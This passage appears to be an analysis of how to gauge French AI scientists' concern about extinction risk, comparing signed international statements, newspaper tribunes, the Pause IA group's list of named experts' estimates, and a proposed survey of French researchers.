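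Both statements with usable lists of names are in English. French scientists who want to warn the public can also sign a *tribune*, a collective letter to a national newspaper, and a count of international statements misses anyone who signed only letters of that kind. The French totals are therefore a minimum for the number of French experts willing to warn about AI, and the same is true of the German ones. The campaign group Pause IA publishes in French, but it asks readers to join the group, and its membership does not show how many are scientists.

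Its page ranks the estimates of about twenty named people, including Elon Musk and Hinton, which gives some indication of what French readers hear from experts. LeCun is the only French scientist on the list apart from Bengio, and his estimate is the lowest. A group that wanted to alarm French readers would surely have included an equally famous French scientist who was worried, if it had found one with a published estimate.

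A survey that asked AI researchers in several countries the same question would avoid most of these problems, because it would not depend on who was invited to sign or willing to be named. Pause IA cites a 2023 survey of machine-learning researchers in which the median estimate of the risk was between 5 and 10 per cent, depending on the wording. It gives a single worldwide result, with no figure for France. A random sample of about 150 French researchers would be enough to estimate, to within 8 percentage points, the share who consider extinction a serious risk.
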